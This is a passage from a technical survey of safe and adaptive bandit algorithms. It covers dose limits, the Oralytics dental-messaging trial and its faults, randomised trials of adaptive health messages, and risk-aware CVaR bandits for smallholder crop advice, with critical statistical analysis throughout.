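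A linear model can predict results at settings far from those tested. If side-effect scores average 1 at 1.0 mA and 1.5 at 1.5 mA, a straight line predicts 3 at 3.0 mA, an untested current. A linear bandit can therefore learn from fewer tests than SafeOpt, but it would miss a nerve that starts to respond only above 2 mA.

Both approaches usually limit average harm. In SafeOpt, a setting with a true average rating of 4.2 counts as safe, even though about a third of single ratings would be below 4 with the noise in the example. This matters little if the noise comes from how the patient uses the scale. But if it comes from real changes in pain, she is in unacceptable pain on about a third of occasions even though the guarantee holds.

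Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the harm that actually occurs. In their model, a larger dose increases both the average harm and its variability. If a is the dose as a fraction of the maximum and the dose-response curve is a straight line, the dose must satisfy

a × (average harm at full dose + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ limit,

where κ measures the variability at full dose and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding the limit each time. Suppose a side-effect score averages 2 at full strength with a standard deviation of 1, and the limit is 1. A rule about average harm allows half strength, at which the score exceeds the limit about half the time. With δ at 5%, the stricter rule allows only 22% of full strength. If the noise is normal, the score then exceeds the limit less than 1% of the time, because the formula also allows for other kinds of noise.

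The algorithm needs no separate safe seed because a dose of zero does no harm in this model. Known limits on the patient's measurements and on the weights also give it a small safe range to start from. But the shape of the dose-response curve must be known in advance, and the algorithm assumes that patients' curves differ only by a scaling factor.

In simulations of 10,000 decisions, the new algorithm exceeded the limit 0.02% of the time, compared with 13% to 24% for one that limited average harm. The second algorithm was not designed to meet the stricter limit, so the comparison mainly shows how much the choice of limit matters. The new algorithm's regret bound does not include the benefit lost to caution, because it compares the algorithm with the best policy under the same strict limit. Dragazis and Pacchiano also tested the algorithm on records of ageing batteries, with current as the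 dose and temperature as the harm. They leave a thorough study in clinical settings to future work.

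## Oralytics, an algorithm that learned during a dental health trial

Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease, used an algorithm to decide twice a day whether to send a message encouraging the user to brush well. A wrong decision meant an unnecessary message or a missed reminder, which is far less harmful than a wrong dose or an excessive current. The algorithm could therefore learn by trying actions on users without first establishing which ones were safe.

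Small harms can still add up, because people who receive too many messages may start to ignore them. The developers, mainly at Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), also could not improvise fixes to the algorithm during the trial, because the trial's funder, the US National Institutes of Health, requires researchers to register a trial's design in advance.

### Seventy days, 140 decisions

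*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial that enrolled 79 patients of UCLA dental clinics and ran from September 2023 to July 2024. Each participant received an electric toothbrush with sensors and used the app for 70 days, which gave the algorithm 140 decisions per person. The messages offered gifts for the participant or a charity, asked questions, or commented on recent brushing.

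The algorithm decided at random whether to send each message and recorded the probabilities it used. This design, called a *micro-randomised trial*, lets researchers compare how the same people brush after a message and after none. Because the probabilities depended only on recorded facts, the trial avoided the confounding that made the sepsis records hard to interpret. The trial could not show whether people brushed better with the app than without it, because every participant had the app.

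The brushing score was the seconds spent brushing minus the seconds of excessive pressure, up to a maximum of 180. The maximum kept the algorithm from encouraging people to brush too long. Participants scored zero in 48% of the half-day periods and averaged 131 seconds in the rest.

### A charge for too many messages

The algorithm's reward was the brushing score minus a cost for over-prompting. If no message went out, the cost was zero. For each message sent, it was

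cost = ξ₁ × [recent brushing > 111 seconds and recent messages > 50%] + ξ₂ × [recent messages > 80%],

where each bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. "Recent" means an average over the past week that gives more weight to the latest days. With invented values of 20 for ξ₁ and 40 for ξ₂, a message to someone who brushes well and received messages 60% of the time would cost 20 points. If that person then scored 120, the reward would be 100. At 90% of the time, both charges would apply and the reward would be 60.

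The cost is included because bandit algorithms do not account for the risk that a message today makes people less responsive tomorrow. A full reinforcement-learning method could try to learn such delayed effects, but the developers judged 140 noisy decisions per person too few for that (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). They call the cost a "crude proxy" for the delayed effects. Experts chose the thresholds, and the algorithm could not correct them during the trial. The 111-second figure was the median brushing time in ROBAS 2, an earlier study that tracked 32 people for about a month without sending them messages.

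### One model for everybody

One person's brushing varies too much to show the effect of a message. In the pilot study, the variation the model did not explain had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. Even at the end of the trial, if half of one person's 140 decisions had led to a message, the estimate of its average effect would have a 95% margin of error of about 21 seconds. Combining data from the 72 participants with usable records reduces the margin to about 2.4 seconds.

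The algorithm therefore used *full pooling*, fitting one model to all the data and applying it to everyone. This can serve unusual people badly. After the trial, Trella and colleagues built a simulation from the 72 participants' data and ran it 500 times with pooling and 500 times with a separate model for each person. The average brushing score was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 with separate models. At the 25th percentile, which reflects people who brush little, the score was 43.0 with both.

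The researchers conclude that pooling was worthwhile, but a gain of a third of a second is too small to matter in practice. The result is more useful as reassurance that pooling did not noticeably hurt the people who brushed least. MiWaves, a trial of a similar algorithm for reducing cannabis use, used a compromise between the two approaches, a shared model with an adjustment for each person.

### A prior from nine people

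The algorithm started with a prior on when messages help, based on a pilot study of nine people, each followed for 35 days. The developers fitted a model to each person's data and used the average estimate as the prior mean for any feature whose standardised effect averaged more than 0.15. For the other features, they set the prior mean to zero and halved the standard deviation, so that it would take more data to move these estimates away from zero.

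The developers made one exception, for the basic effect of a message, which averaged −57 seconds in the pilot. They believed that a message could only improve the next brushing or leave it unchanged, so they set this value to zero. They kept a separate estimate of +53 seconds for messages to people who had opened the app the day before.

The pilot model added these two numbers to estimate a message's effect on someone who had opened the app and was otherwise at the model's reference values. Their sum implies that a message made brushing about 5 seconds worse. The developers dropped the first number and kept the second, so the algorithm's prior predicted an improvement of 53 seconds for the same person. The second number was also unreliable, since its median across the nine people was only 21.

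This prior was too weak to distort the algorithm's choices for long because, given the noise in brushing, results from about five decisions would count as much as the prior. However, the algorithm chose messages from the prior alone until the first weekly update after the 15th participant joined, which the developers expected to take about five weeks.

### From an estimated effect to a probability

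The model treats the reward as

reward = baseline + (A − π) × effect + noise,

where A is 1 if the algorithm sends a message and 0 if not, and π is the probability with which it sends one. The baseline describes how well the person would be expected to brush anyway. Subtracting π from A, called *action centring*, helps keep errors in the baseline from distorting the estimated effect. The effect is a weighted sum,

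effect = β₀ + β₁ × evening + β₂ × recent brushing + β₃ × recent messages + β₄ × opened app yesterday.

Ordinary Thompson sampling would send a message with the current probability that the effect is positive. Oralytics instead averages a smooth function of the effect over its current distribution:

π = E[ρ(effect)], with ρ(x) = 0.2 + 0.6 / (1 + 5e^(−0.515x)).

Here x is in seconds. The function gives 0.21 for an effect of −5 seconds, 0.30 for zero, 0.63 for 5 seconds and 0.78 for 10. (The design paper's text has a 3 where this formula has a 5, but only 5 gives the paper's stated value of 0.3 at zero.)

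On a participant's first morning, the algorithm has no brushing or messages to look back on and codes both averages as −1, the lowest value. The participant has not opened the app the day before, so the effect is β₀ − β₂ − β₃. The prior gives these three weights a mean of zero and standard deviations of 17, 33 and 35 seconds. The effect therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(17² + 33² + 35²), or 51 seconds. Compared with this wide range, ρ rises almost abruptly from 0.2 to 0.8 at about 3 seconds. The probability of a message is then close to

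0.2 + 0.6 × Pr(effect > 3.1) = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.476 = 0.49.

The probability at the first decision is therefore close to 0.5. If the same person had opened the app the day before, the prior's 53 seconds would raise it to about 0.65.

Smoothing makes repeated runs of the trial more consistent. When a message makes no difference, its estimated effect falls slightly above or below zero by chance. Ordinary Thompson sampling might send that message 90% of the time in one run and 10% in another, even after a great deal of data. This chance difference would affect all participants at once because the algorithm pools their data. With the smooth function, precise estimates slightly above or below zero both give a probability near 0.3.

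### The price of usable data

The limits of 0.2 and 0.8 ensure that researchers can still compare the two options after the algorithm estimates that one is better. If it sent messages 98% of the time, measuring their effect would take about 13 times as many decisions as a 50:50 split. At 80%, it would take about 1.6 times as many.

Gathering this extra information leaves participants somewhat worse off. Even if the algorithm were certain that a message adds 10 seconds of brushing, it would withhold the message at 22% of decisions, or about 30 of a person's 140. This would reduce brushing by an average of about 2 seconds per half-day. If it were certain that messages made no difference, it would still send one at 30% of decisions, or 42. The harm is small when the action is a notification, but doctors could hardly give one patient in five a drug dose they were confident was worse.

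The algorithm updated once a week, at 4:04 on Sunday morning, partly because daily updates would have made the later calculation of standard errors more demanding. Pooling data across people also complicates that calculation, because each person's results influence the messages that others receive.

Later analysis also depends on records that nobody can reconstruct if the software doesn't save them. According to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024), Oralytics stored states, actions, rewards, the probability of selecting each action, the seeds of its random-number generators, the raw sensor data used to calculate each reward, and every version of the code.

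### Testing on simulated brushers

The developers had no established simulator like the one for type 1 diabetes. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) describes an early stage of the work, when the available brushing data came from ROBAS 2, whose toothbrushes recorded only how long people brushed. For the final tests, the developers used data from ROBAS 3, which followed 31 people for 90 days and also measured brushing pressure.

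The developers fitted a model to each of the 31 people and used it to simulate a participant's brushing. They took the probability that a participant would open the app from the pilot study. They then ran competing versions of the algorithm through simulated 70-day trials. They compared pooled and separate models, daily and weekly updates, and steeper and flatter versions of ρ, and tuned the penalty for over-prompting.

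Pooling beat separate models in every variant of this test bed. Daily updates were little better than weekly ones, possibly because a phone could download new decisions only when its owner opened the app, so many people would not have received the fresher decisions.

Developers can use such a test bed to find algorithms that learn too slowly from noisy data in which half the scores are zero. They can't use it to test whether messages work, because nobody in ROBAS 3 received any, so the developers had to assume how people would respond. A design that performs best under many different assumptions is therefore a safer choice than one that scores highly under a single set. The pilot did include messages, but the developers decided against basing a second test bed on it because it had only nine people and lasted 35 days, so they would have had to extrapolate half of each simulated trial.

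After the trial, Trella and colleagues built a simulation using data on real responses to messages. It reproduced the overall pattern of brushing well. Simulated participants scored zero in 47.3% of periods, compared with 47.7% in the trial. But the researchers again designed the simulation so that a message could never make the next brushing worse, which meant it could not show the possible harm suggested by the pilot estimates.

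### What broke, and what happened next

An algorithm that learns during a trial depends on a chain of software, any part of which can fail. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) sorts faults into three levels. A red fault harms participants' experience or the scientific value of the data and needs immediate repair. A yellow fault stops the algorithm from learning or choosing actions properly. A green fault only has to be documented so that analysts can allow for it later.

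The algorithm had fallbacks in place before the trial began. Each morning it prepared a schedule for the full 70 days, which the phone collected when the participant opened the app. It used current data to make decisions for the current day. For the next two weeks, it used the latest brushing average and assumed that the participant would not open the app. It made later decisions by coin toss. If the phone couldn't get a new schedule, it followed the last one it had saved. If the algorithm couldn't make a schedule normally, it chose every action by coin toss. It left missing or malformed data out of its learning.

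A random default is acceptable here because neither sending nor withholding a message is dangerous, but a sepsis system that lost its data could not safely choose doses at random.

| Fault in Oralytics | People affected | How it came to light | What happened instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's server went down for two days in November 2023 and two in January 2024 | 23, then 24 | Automatic check | Phones used their saved schedules |
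| The algorithm could not read its own database on three days | 1, 1 and 5 | Automatic check | Coin tosses decided the messages |
| Data on app use failed to arrive for six days in November and two in December 2023 | 1 each time | Automatic check | The algorithm did not learn from the affected data |
| The central software did not wait for all the schedules and sent some phones blank ones | Number not published | Staff saw on a dashboard that few people had messages scheduled | Those phones had no scheduled messages until the repair on the next business day |

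One of the failures to obtain app data happened because the trial grew. With more participants, the algorithm sent more requests per minute than the central software allowed and received empty replies. An automatic email alerted the engineers, who then arranged a more efficient way to make the requests.

The researchers classed the blank schedules as a green fault because the algorithm itself had worked correctly. Participants still missed messages, one of the main harms the monitoring was meant to prevent. A severity scale based on which component failed can understate the effect on people.

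Two other problems are missing from the published table of faults. An engineering error spoiled the saved data of seven of the 79 participants. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also excluded ten participants from its analysis because faulty synchronisation had delivered messages outside the intended 70 days. By the researchers' definitions, lost data and messages to people who have left a trial are both serious. The monitoring was good at detecting crashes and missing inputs, but serious problems could occur without a red alert.

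MiWaves ran from March to May 2024 with 122 people aged 18 to 25 who regularly used cannabis. Its algorithm also made two decisions a day, for 30 days, but its reward was engagement with the app rather than lower cannabis use. The team had more time to prepare than the Oralytics team and wrote more specific checks, which helped it trace faults faster.

On the first day, MiWaves staff removed several people who had joined fraudulently, but the central software didn't send the removals to the algorithm. The algorithm's list of participants no longer matched the real one, and one participant received the decision meant for another. The engineers fixed this within a day, but in a drug trial the same mistake could have given a patient someone else's dose.

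The server also ran out of memory twice during MiWaves, which crashed the algorithm and its database. The team had not foreseen this, so it added memory and an automatic warning. The warning went off once later in the trial, early enough for the engineers to add more memory. In another crash, the algorithm stopped halfway through its daily update. Because it had not marked the update as complete, it restarted with the previous day's policy instead of a half-finished one.

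Neither trial detected an unreasonable number of messages or a probability outside its limits. Oralytics staff had to look for these problems by hand, whereas MiWaves checked automatically.

### Whether the algorithm learned

Trella and colleagues measured the algorithm's confidence in a message by dividing its estimated effect by the standard deviation of that estimate. If this ratio rises week after week, the algorithm appears to have learned that the message works. But the algorithm chooses its data partly at random, so the same trend can arise by chance.

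To separate the two, the researchers used a *re-sampling analysis*. They changed their simulation so that messages had no effect in one situation, then simulated the whole trial 500 times. These runs show how strong a trend can arise by chance. If the trend in the real trial is much stronger than the trends in these simulations, the algorithm has probably learned something. The researchers did this for 16 situations, one for each combination of time of day (morning or evening), recent brushing (low or high), recent messages (few or many), and whether the person had opened the app.

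In three of the situations, the results were as follows:

| Situation | Recent brushing | Recent messages | Opened app the day before | What the algorithm appeared to learn | Re-sampling result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% of the time | No | Messages help | Probably real |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% of the time | Yes | Messages do not help | Probably real |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% of the time | No | Messages help | Probably chance |

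In the third situation the ratio rose during the trial, and anyone who saw only that graph would have concluded that the algorithm had succeeded. The prior, based on pilot data, was that messages would work best for people who had opened the app, and the first two results also go against it.

The evidence that the algorithm really learned is still modest. Examining 16 situations raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many policies does. The researchers judged the trends from plots and reported no correction for the number of situations. The analysis also relies on the simulation's model of how people brush.

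Gullapalli and colleagues report that participants received messages in 34% of periods. This is close to the 30% that the formula gives when the algorithm is confident that a message has no effect. The average could hide large differences between situations, but we would expect it if the algorithm found little benefit in most of them.

The algorithm could learn which situations suit a message without improving people's teeth. The re-sampling analysis doesn't estimate how much extra brushing the algorithm produced, and Trella and colleagues left the trial's main planned analysis for separate publication.

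### Messages that came after brushing

Some messages arrived too late to prompt the brushing they were meant to encourage. Before the trial, participants gave their usual brushing times, and the app used these to schedule messages throughout the 70 days. Gullapalli and colleagues later compared the schedule with the toothbrush records of 69 participants. Participants both received a message and brushed in 1,808 half-day periods, and in 47.6% of these they brushed first. When the message came first, they brushed an average of 2.2 hours later.

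In about 26% of the 3,319 periods with a message, the message arrived after brushing. These late messages also make learning harder. If a timely message adds 10 seconds and a late one adds nothing, the average effect is 7.4 seconds, which takes about 1.8 times as many decisions to detect as a 10-second effect. The algorithm could not correct this because it could choose whether to send a message but not when.

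Gullapalli and colleagues therefore developed a method that keeps updating its estimate of when each person will brush and schedules messages accordingly. They count a scheduled time as successful if the person brushes within a set number of hours afterwards. By this measure, the adaptive schedule consistently did better than the fixed times on the trial's records and in simulations. The measure covers only timing, so whether better-timed messages improve brushing remains to be tested.

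A follow-up randomised trial already uses the new method. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence* lists a planned enrolment of 230 adults at community dental clinics in California. After a two-week introduction, half will receive the usual instructions for 19 weeks, and the other half will also receive coaching through Oralytics. Both groups use the electronic toothbrush, so the researchers can measure how often and how long everyone brushes.

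The team had expected to begin the trial in spring 2025, but it started later. BiotechHunter's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, an earlier copy of the registry entry, lists a start date of November 2025 and an expected completion date of May 2027 for the main data. A later copy on the trial-listing site Syfrah lists a start date of January 2026 and a status of enrolling by invitation. Gullapalli and colleagues report only preliminary results on timing, which agree with their earlier tests.

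The comparison group will show whether the whole coaching package improves brushing. The package combines feedback, educational material, small rewards and an algorithm that learns. No group will receive the same coaching on a fixed or random schedule, so the trial will not show how much of any improvement came from the algorithm's learning.

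## Randomised trials of adaptive health messages

Unlike the Oralytics trial, several trials of messages chosen by a learning algorithm have included a comparison group, and their results depend heavily on what that group received.

### Better than nothing, or better than random

A group that receives no messages shows what would have happened without them. In PEARL, a trial of walking prompts, people who received no prompts walked 289 more steps a day in the final month than before the trial. Without that group, researchers might have credited the prompts with the increase.

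Comparing adaptive messages with no messages can't show that learning helped, because any reminder might have worked as well. To test learning, a trial needs another group that receives messages from the same collection, just as often, but chosen at random. The groups then differ only in how their messages are chosen.

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports REINFORCE, a trial of texts about taking diabetes medicine. The trial randomised 60 patients at a Boston hospital to daily adaptive texts or no texts for six months; no group received non-adaptive texts. Electronic pill bottles recorded when patients took their tablets, and the reward was the share of doses taken each day. A contextual bandit chose features of the next text, such as a positive or negative tone, or a report on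 the patient's past week.

Patients who received texts took 74.3% of their doses, compared with 67.7% of those who did not. Adjusting for differences between the groups widened the gap to 13.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). The interval for the unadjusted gap of 6.6 points is about −9 to 22, which includes zero, so the finding depends on the adjustment. Lauffenburger and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the benefit of personalising the texts from the benefit of sending them.

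Earlier research does not settle either point. The review *Digital interventions in medication adherence* cites an analysis of heart disease trials in which text messages improved adherence in only 10 of 18 studies. The review found no study that directly compared tailored with generic texts for improving adherence.

Lauffenburger and colleagues also report that the algorithm changed its choice of messages and predicted adherence better as the trial went on, but such changes are weak evidence of learning. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined HeartSteps, a trial of prompts to be active. For 18 of 63 users, the algorithm seemed to have learned that prompts consistently helped or consistently did not. A re-sampling analysis like the one for Oralytics produced a more extreme count by chance in about 20% of runs. However, 17 of the 18 real cases pointed towards a benefit,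 more than in any simulated run.

### A random group that received fewer messages

In the DIAMANTE trial, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024, *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*) analysed 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression, though they had planned to recruit 276. For 24 weeks, one group received texts about walking chosen by Thompson sampling, another received texts picked at random from the same collection, and a third received only a weekly question about mood.

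In the fitted trend lines, daily steps rose from 3,197 to 3,803 (19%) in the adaptive group, from 3,698 to 3,757 in the random group, and from 3,480 to 3,616 in the mood-question group. The difference in trends was statistically significant, and Aguilera and colleagues conclude that the algorithm increased physical activity.

However, the adaptive group finished only 46 steps ahead of the random group, after starting about 500 behind. A group that starts low by chance tends to rise back toward the average regardless of treatment. The statistical model also allowed starting levels, but not trends, to vary between people, which usually makes a difference in trends look more certain than it is. Among participants recruited online, who made up most of the sample, the trends did not differ significantly between the groups.

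The algorithm's group also received more texts than the random group. Both could receive up to two a day, but the algorithm seldom withheld a text, so its group averaged about 1.85 a day and the random group 1.56. If the adaptive texts did help, simply sending more texts might have helped as much.

### Thirteen thousand Fitbit users

In PEARL, a far larger trial, researchers at Google, Cambridge and elsewhere enrolled 13,463 American users of Fitbit activity trackers for 60 days (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*). One group received no prompts. The other three received one prompt a day, in the morning or afternoon, from a shared collection covering six themes.

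In the random group, the theme and time were random. In the fixed group, they depended on an initial survey about what kept each person from walking. In the RL group, a contextual bandit chose among the 12 combinations, using data such as age, past steps and recent activity. It was retrained weekly on pooled data from the participants. The reward was the change in steps over the 24 hours after a prompt, relative to the person's usual level.

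The table shows the differences in steps per day, after subtracting each group's pre-trial average. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Comparison | Month 1 (95% interval) | Month 2 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts vs none | +78 (−79 to 234) | +63 (−102 to 228) |
| RL vs none | +296 (140 to 452) | +210 (46 to 374) |
| RL vs random prompts | +218 (64 to 372) | +147 (−15 to 309) |
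| RL vs fixed prompts | +238 (86 to 390) | +135 (−25 to 295) |

The RL group did better than every other group in the first month, but the planned endpoint was the second month, when its lead over random and fixed prompts was no longer statistically significant. The fixed prompts, which often suggested using sidewalks or stairs that people did not have nearby, did no better than random ones.

The abstract presents the 210-step lead over no prompts as a prespecified primary result, but the methods section lists four comparisons and this is not one of them. None of those four was significant at two months. Lee and colleagues registered the trial retrospectively, which makes it harder to check what they had planned.

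The analysis covered 7,711 people, or 57% of those enrolled (the article says 68%, which does not match its counts). Another 1,522 withdrew and 1,511 recorded too few days of steps. The analysis kept 55% of the group without prompts and 59% of the RL group. This difference could bias the comparison if people losing interest in walking were more likely to drop out. The participants were volunteers who already owned a tracker, and 86% of those analysed were women, so the results may not apply to other people.

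It is also unclear how often the RL group received the prompt that the algorithm recommended. Lee and colleagues write that the algorithm chose at random with probability ε, and that ε was 0.7 or 0.8. If so, most prompts were random, and people received the recommended one on only 27% to 36% of days, including days when a random choice happened to match it. But Lee and colleagues also write that a lower ε means more exploration, which would be true only if ε were the probability of following the recommendation. In that case, only 20% to 30% of prompts were random. If the first description is right, the trial tested a heavily diluted version of what the algorithm had learned.

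### How many people it takes

In a trial that compares adaptive messages with random ones, both groups receive messages, so the difference in effect is likely to be smaller than in a trial that compares messages with no messages. Halving the difference a trial must detect quadruples the number of people it needs.

PEARL's planners estimated that they needed 1,392 people per group to detect a difference of 200 steps. They analysed more than that, but given the published standard error of 83 steps, the true difference had to be at least 232 steps for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true advantage over random prompts was 147 steps, the chance was 43%. Raising it to 80% would require analysing about 4,800 people per group, or enrolling about 8,400 at PEARL's rate of loss.

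Part of this shortfall may come from the analysis. The published standard errors almost exactly match those obtained by treating the baseline and final months as measurements of different people. Active people tend to stay active, so treating the data this way probably overstates the uncertainty. A simple comparison of final-month averages puts RL 149 steps ahead of random prompts, with an interval of 17 to 280. That was not the planned analysis, and the result would not remain significant after PEARL's correction for four comparisons. Pooling data across participants, by contrast, makes ordinary standard errors too small. The two-month result is therefore inconclusive and does not show that learning had no effect.

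REINFORCE had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its planners assumed that adherence would have a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points across patients, but the actual figure was about 30. Detecting a 10-point difference therefore required about 140 patients per group instead of 25.

### Better moods, fewer symptoms?

An algorithm can raise its reward without improving anyone's health. StayWell, a 60-day programme of mental-health texts, used a daily mood rating from 1 to 9 as the reward, but the trial measured success by questionnaires on depression and anxiety. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) compared tips chosen by an algorithm, random tips, and requests for mood ratings with no tips.

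Depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 24, fell by 3.1 points in the adaptive group, 2.5 in the random group and 2.7 in the group without tips. Neither these differences nor those in anxiety were statistically significant. Everyone rated their mood, so the trial cannot show whether rating helped or people would have recovered anyway. About 310 to 320 people per group completed the final survey, but reliably detecting the observed 0.64-point gap between adaptive and random tips would take about 900 per group.

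After seeing these results, the researchers looked at subgroups. Among the 403 people with mild or minimal depression at the start, scores fell by 1.2 points more with adaptive tips than with random ones. This was one of four subgroups, so the result may be a false positive. It is enough to justify another trial, but not enough to justify giving the algorithm to people with mild symptoms.

A coding error also led the team to remove 97 people who had not received the algorithm's messages as intended. With them included, the adaptive group had at least 475 people, compared with 377 and 366 in the other two groups, although randomisation was meant to produce equal groups. The article does not explain the difference.

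The algorithm may have had very little to learn. Figueroa, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing digital mental health*, analysed the random group and found that none of the six types of tip raised the mood rating three hours later by more than 0.06 points on average. Some types appeared to help people in poor health when sent in the morning, so personalisation could still have value. But StayWell fitted a separate model to each person and had 60 days to compare 21 combinations of message type and time. Even if someone's mood varied by only one point from day to day, the estimated effect of one type of tip would have a standard error of about 0.5 points.

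A project in India tested the link between reward and health more directly. The charity ARMMAN sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, and its staff can phone only some of them to encourage them to listen. The project's algorithm, SAHELI, chose whom to phone. It counted a woman as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, report a seven-week trial with 23,003 women. Phoning the women the algorithm chose reduced the loss of engagement by 32% compared with no calls. Phoning women in rotation reduced it by 5%, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two ways of choosing was also not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.098).

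Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, then tested whether more listening led to healthier behaviour. In two of three cohorts, 31% of mothers who had received a call were taking calcium after the birth, compared with 24% of similar mothers who had not. The third cohort showed no significant difference. Of the 22 questions in the survey results, two showed differences that were significant at the 5% level, and about one would do so by chance. The second question asked for the baby's birth weight, but only answers of 2.5 kilograms or more counted as correct, so a mother who accurately reported a lighter baby would apparently have scored zero. The comparison also excluded women who were chosen for a call but did not answer, while keeping women in the control group who might not have answered one. The evidence linking listening to health is therefore weak.

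PEARL's reward, steps over the next 24 hours, is closer to its outcome, but it does not measure whether people keep walking after that. Lee and colleagues suggest this as a reason the lead shrank in the second month, although the decline could be due to chance. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a planned trial that will follow 150 heart patients for about 36 weeks and use RL for half of them.

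### Annoyance, habit and people who leave

The trials measured only in part whether messages annoyed people, lost their effect through repetition or drove people away.

In StayWell, 54 of the 1,272 people enrolled texted "STOP", and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. They may have found the messages most burdensome. Those who stayed answered 81% of mood requests if they received no tips, 76% with random tips and 74% with adaptive ones. The extra texts may have tired people, and adapting the tips did not prevent the drop in replies.

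PEARL showed the opposite pattern, with more withdrawals among people who received no prompts (13.5%) than in the other groups (10.6%). Those without prompts may have left because the trial offered them nothing. Participants could also switch off notifications, but the article does not say how many did. Surveys are a poor substitute for such counts, since 11% of exit survey respondents in the group without prompts rated the customisation of their prompts favourably even though they had received none.

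DIAMANTE did not assess whether people engaged with the texts. Its algorithm optimised only for step count, and it sent no motivational text on 9% of days, compared with 24% under random choice. HeartSteps, like Oralytics, was designed to account for delayed harm. It kept a running total of recent prompts, multiplied that total by 0.95 at each decision, and used it to set the minimum expected benefit required to send a prompt.

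StayWell also used software to flag replies containing words such as "kill" or "die", and staff reviewed them within 24 hours. Of 20 alerts, 19 were false, including some set off by "skills" and "San Diego". The other came from a participant who had written about wanting to die. The lead researcher checked that the person was safe and sent crisis contacts.

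## Crop advice for smallholder farmers and protection against bad seasons

A farmer who tries a new planting date or fertiliser has to wait until harvest to see how it did, so each field gives one result a year, whereas a health app can learn from a message within a day. The result also depends heavily on the weather, so a practice that does well in a wet year may fail in a dry one. Smallholders often eat much of what they grow, so one failed trial can leave a family hungry.

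### Why the best average can be the wrong goal

Suppose practice A yields 2.0 tonnes of maize per hectare in eight seasons out of ten and 1.5 tonnes in the other two. Practice B yields 2.6 tonnes in eight seasons and 0.2 in two. B has the higher average, 2.12 tonnes against 1.90, so an ordinary bandit algorithm would learn to recommend it. But in the worst fifth of seasons, B yields 1.3 tonnes per hectare less than A. B's extra grain in good years makes up for this only if the family can store it or save the money from selling it.

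One way to account for risk is a *variance penalty*, which scores each practice by

average − λ × variance,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The variance is 0.04 for A and 0.92 for B, so any λ above 0.25 favours A. But the variance also rises when some seasons are unusually good. A practice that yields 2.0 tonnes in eight seasons and 4.0 in two never does worse than A's best season, yet with λ at 1 it scores 1.76 and A scores 1.86.

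*Value at risk* is the yield at the boundary between the worst seasons and the rest. It does not measure how bad the seasons below that boundary are. At the 25% level it is 2.0 tonnes for A and 2.6 for B, so B looks safer, but only because B's failures fill the worst 20% of seasons and so fall below the boundary. Value at risk can also make spreading risk look worse. If two crops each fail in 4% of years, independently, value at risk at the 5% level is the full harvest for either crop. If the farmer plants half the field with each, at least one fails in 7.8% of years, so value at risk falls even though losing everything is much rarer.

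Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of seasons, has the formula

CVaR = maximum over x of { x − E[max(x − yield, 0)] / α },

and the maximum occurs when x is the value at risk. For B at the 25% level this gives 2.6 − (0.2 × 2.4)/0.25 = 0.68 tonnes, against 1.6 for A. CVaR therefore registers how severe the failures are, and unusually good seasons never count against a practice. Splitting a field between two crops also never gives a lower CVaR than the average of the two crops' separate values.

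### A bandit that compares bad seasons

Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*, adapted Thompson sampling to this measure. Their algorithm, B-CVTS, needs no model of how yields vary, because it works directly with the recorded harvests. Before each recommendation it does the following for every practice:

1. It lists the yields recorded so far and adds one imaginary result, the highest yield that is physically possible.
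2. It draws random weights for the items on the list. The weights add up to 1, and every combination is equally likely.
3. It calculates the CVaR of the list, treating the weights as probabilities.

It then recommends the practice with the highest result.

The imaginary harvest lets the algorithm retry a practice after bad luck. Suppose a farmer has tried B once, in a bad year, and harvested 0.2 tonnes, and the upper limit is 4 tonnes. At the 20% level, B scores more than A's 1.5 tonnes only if the random weight on the failed harvest is below about 13%, which also has a 13% chance of happening. After two such failures in a row, the chance falls to 1.7%. Without the imaginary harvest, B would score 0.2 whatever the weights, and the algorithm might never try it again.

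Agronomists can usually estimate an upper limit for a given crop and place. Setting it too high does little damage. In the example, a limit of 10 tonnes would raise the 13% to 17%, and Baudry and colleagues also found that overestimating the limit had little effect in their simulations. *Mathematics of statistical sequential decision-making* (2024) develops versions for when the upper limit is unknown and finds that these versions' assumptions suit simulated maize yields.

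B-CVTS searches for the practice that performs best in bad seasons, but it still explores optimistically and has no safeguard against giving a farmer a practice that fails badly during the search.

Baudry and colleagues measure regret in CVaR, adding up the gap between the best practice and the recommended one over all decisions. They prove a limit like the one for Thompson sampling in dose-finding trials. The expected number of times the algorithm recommends a given inferior practice is about

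ln T / K,

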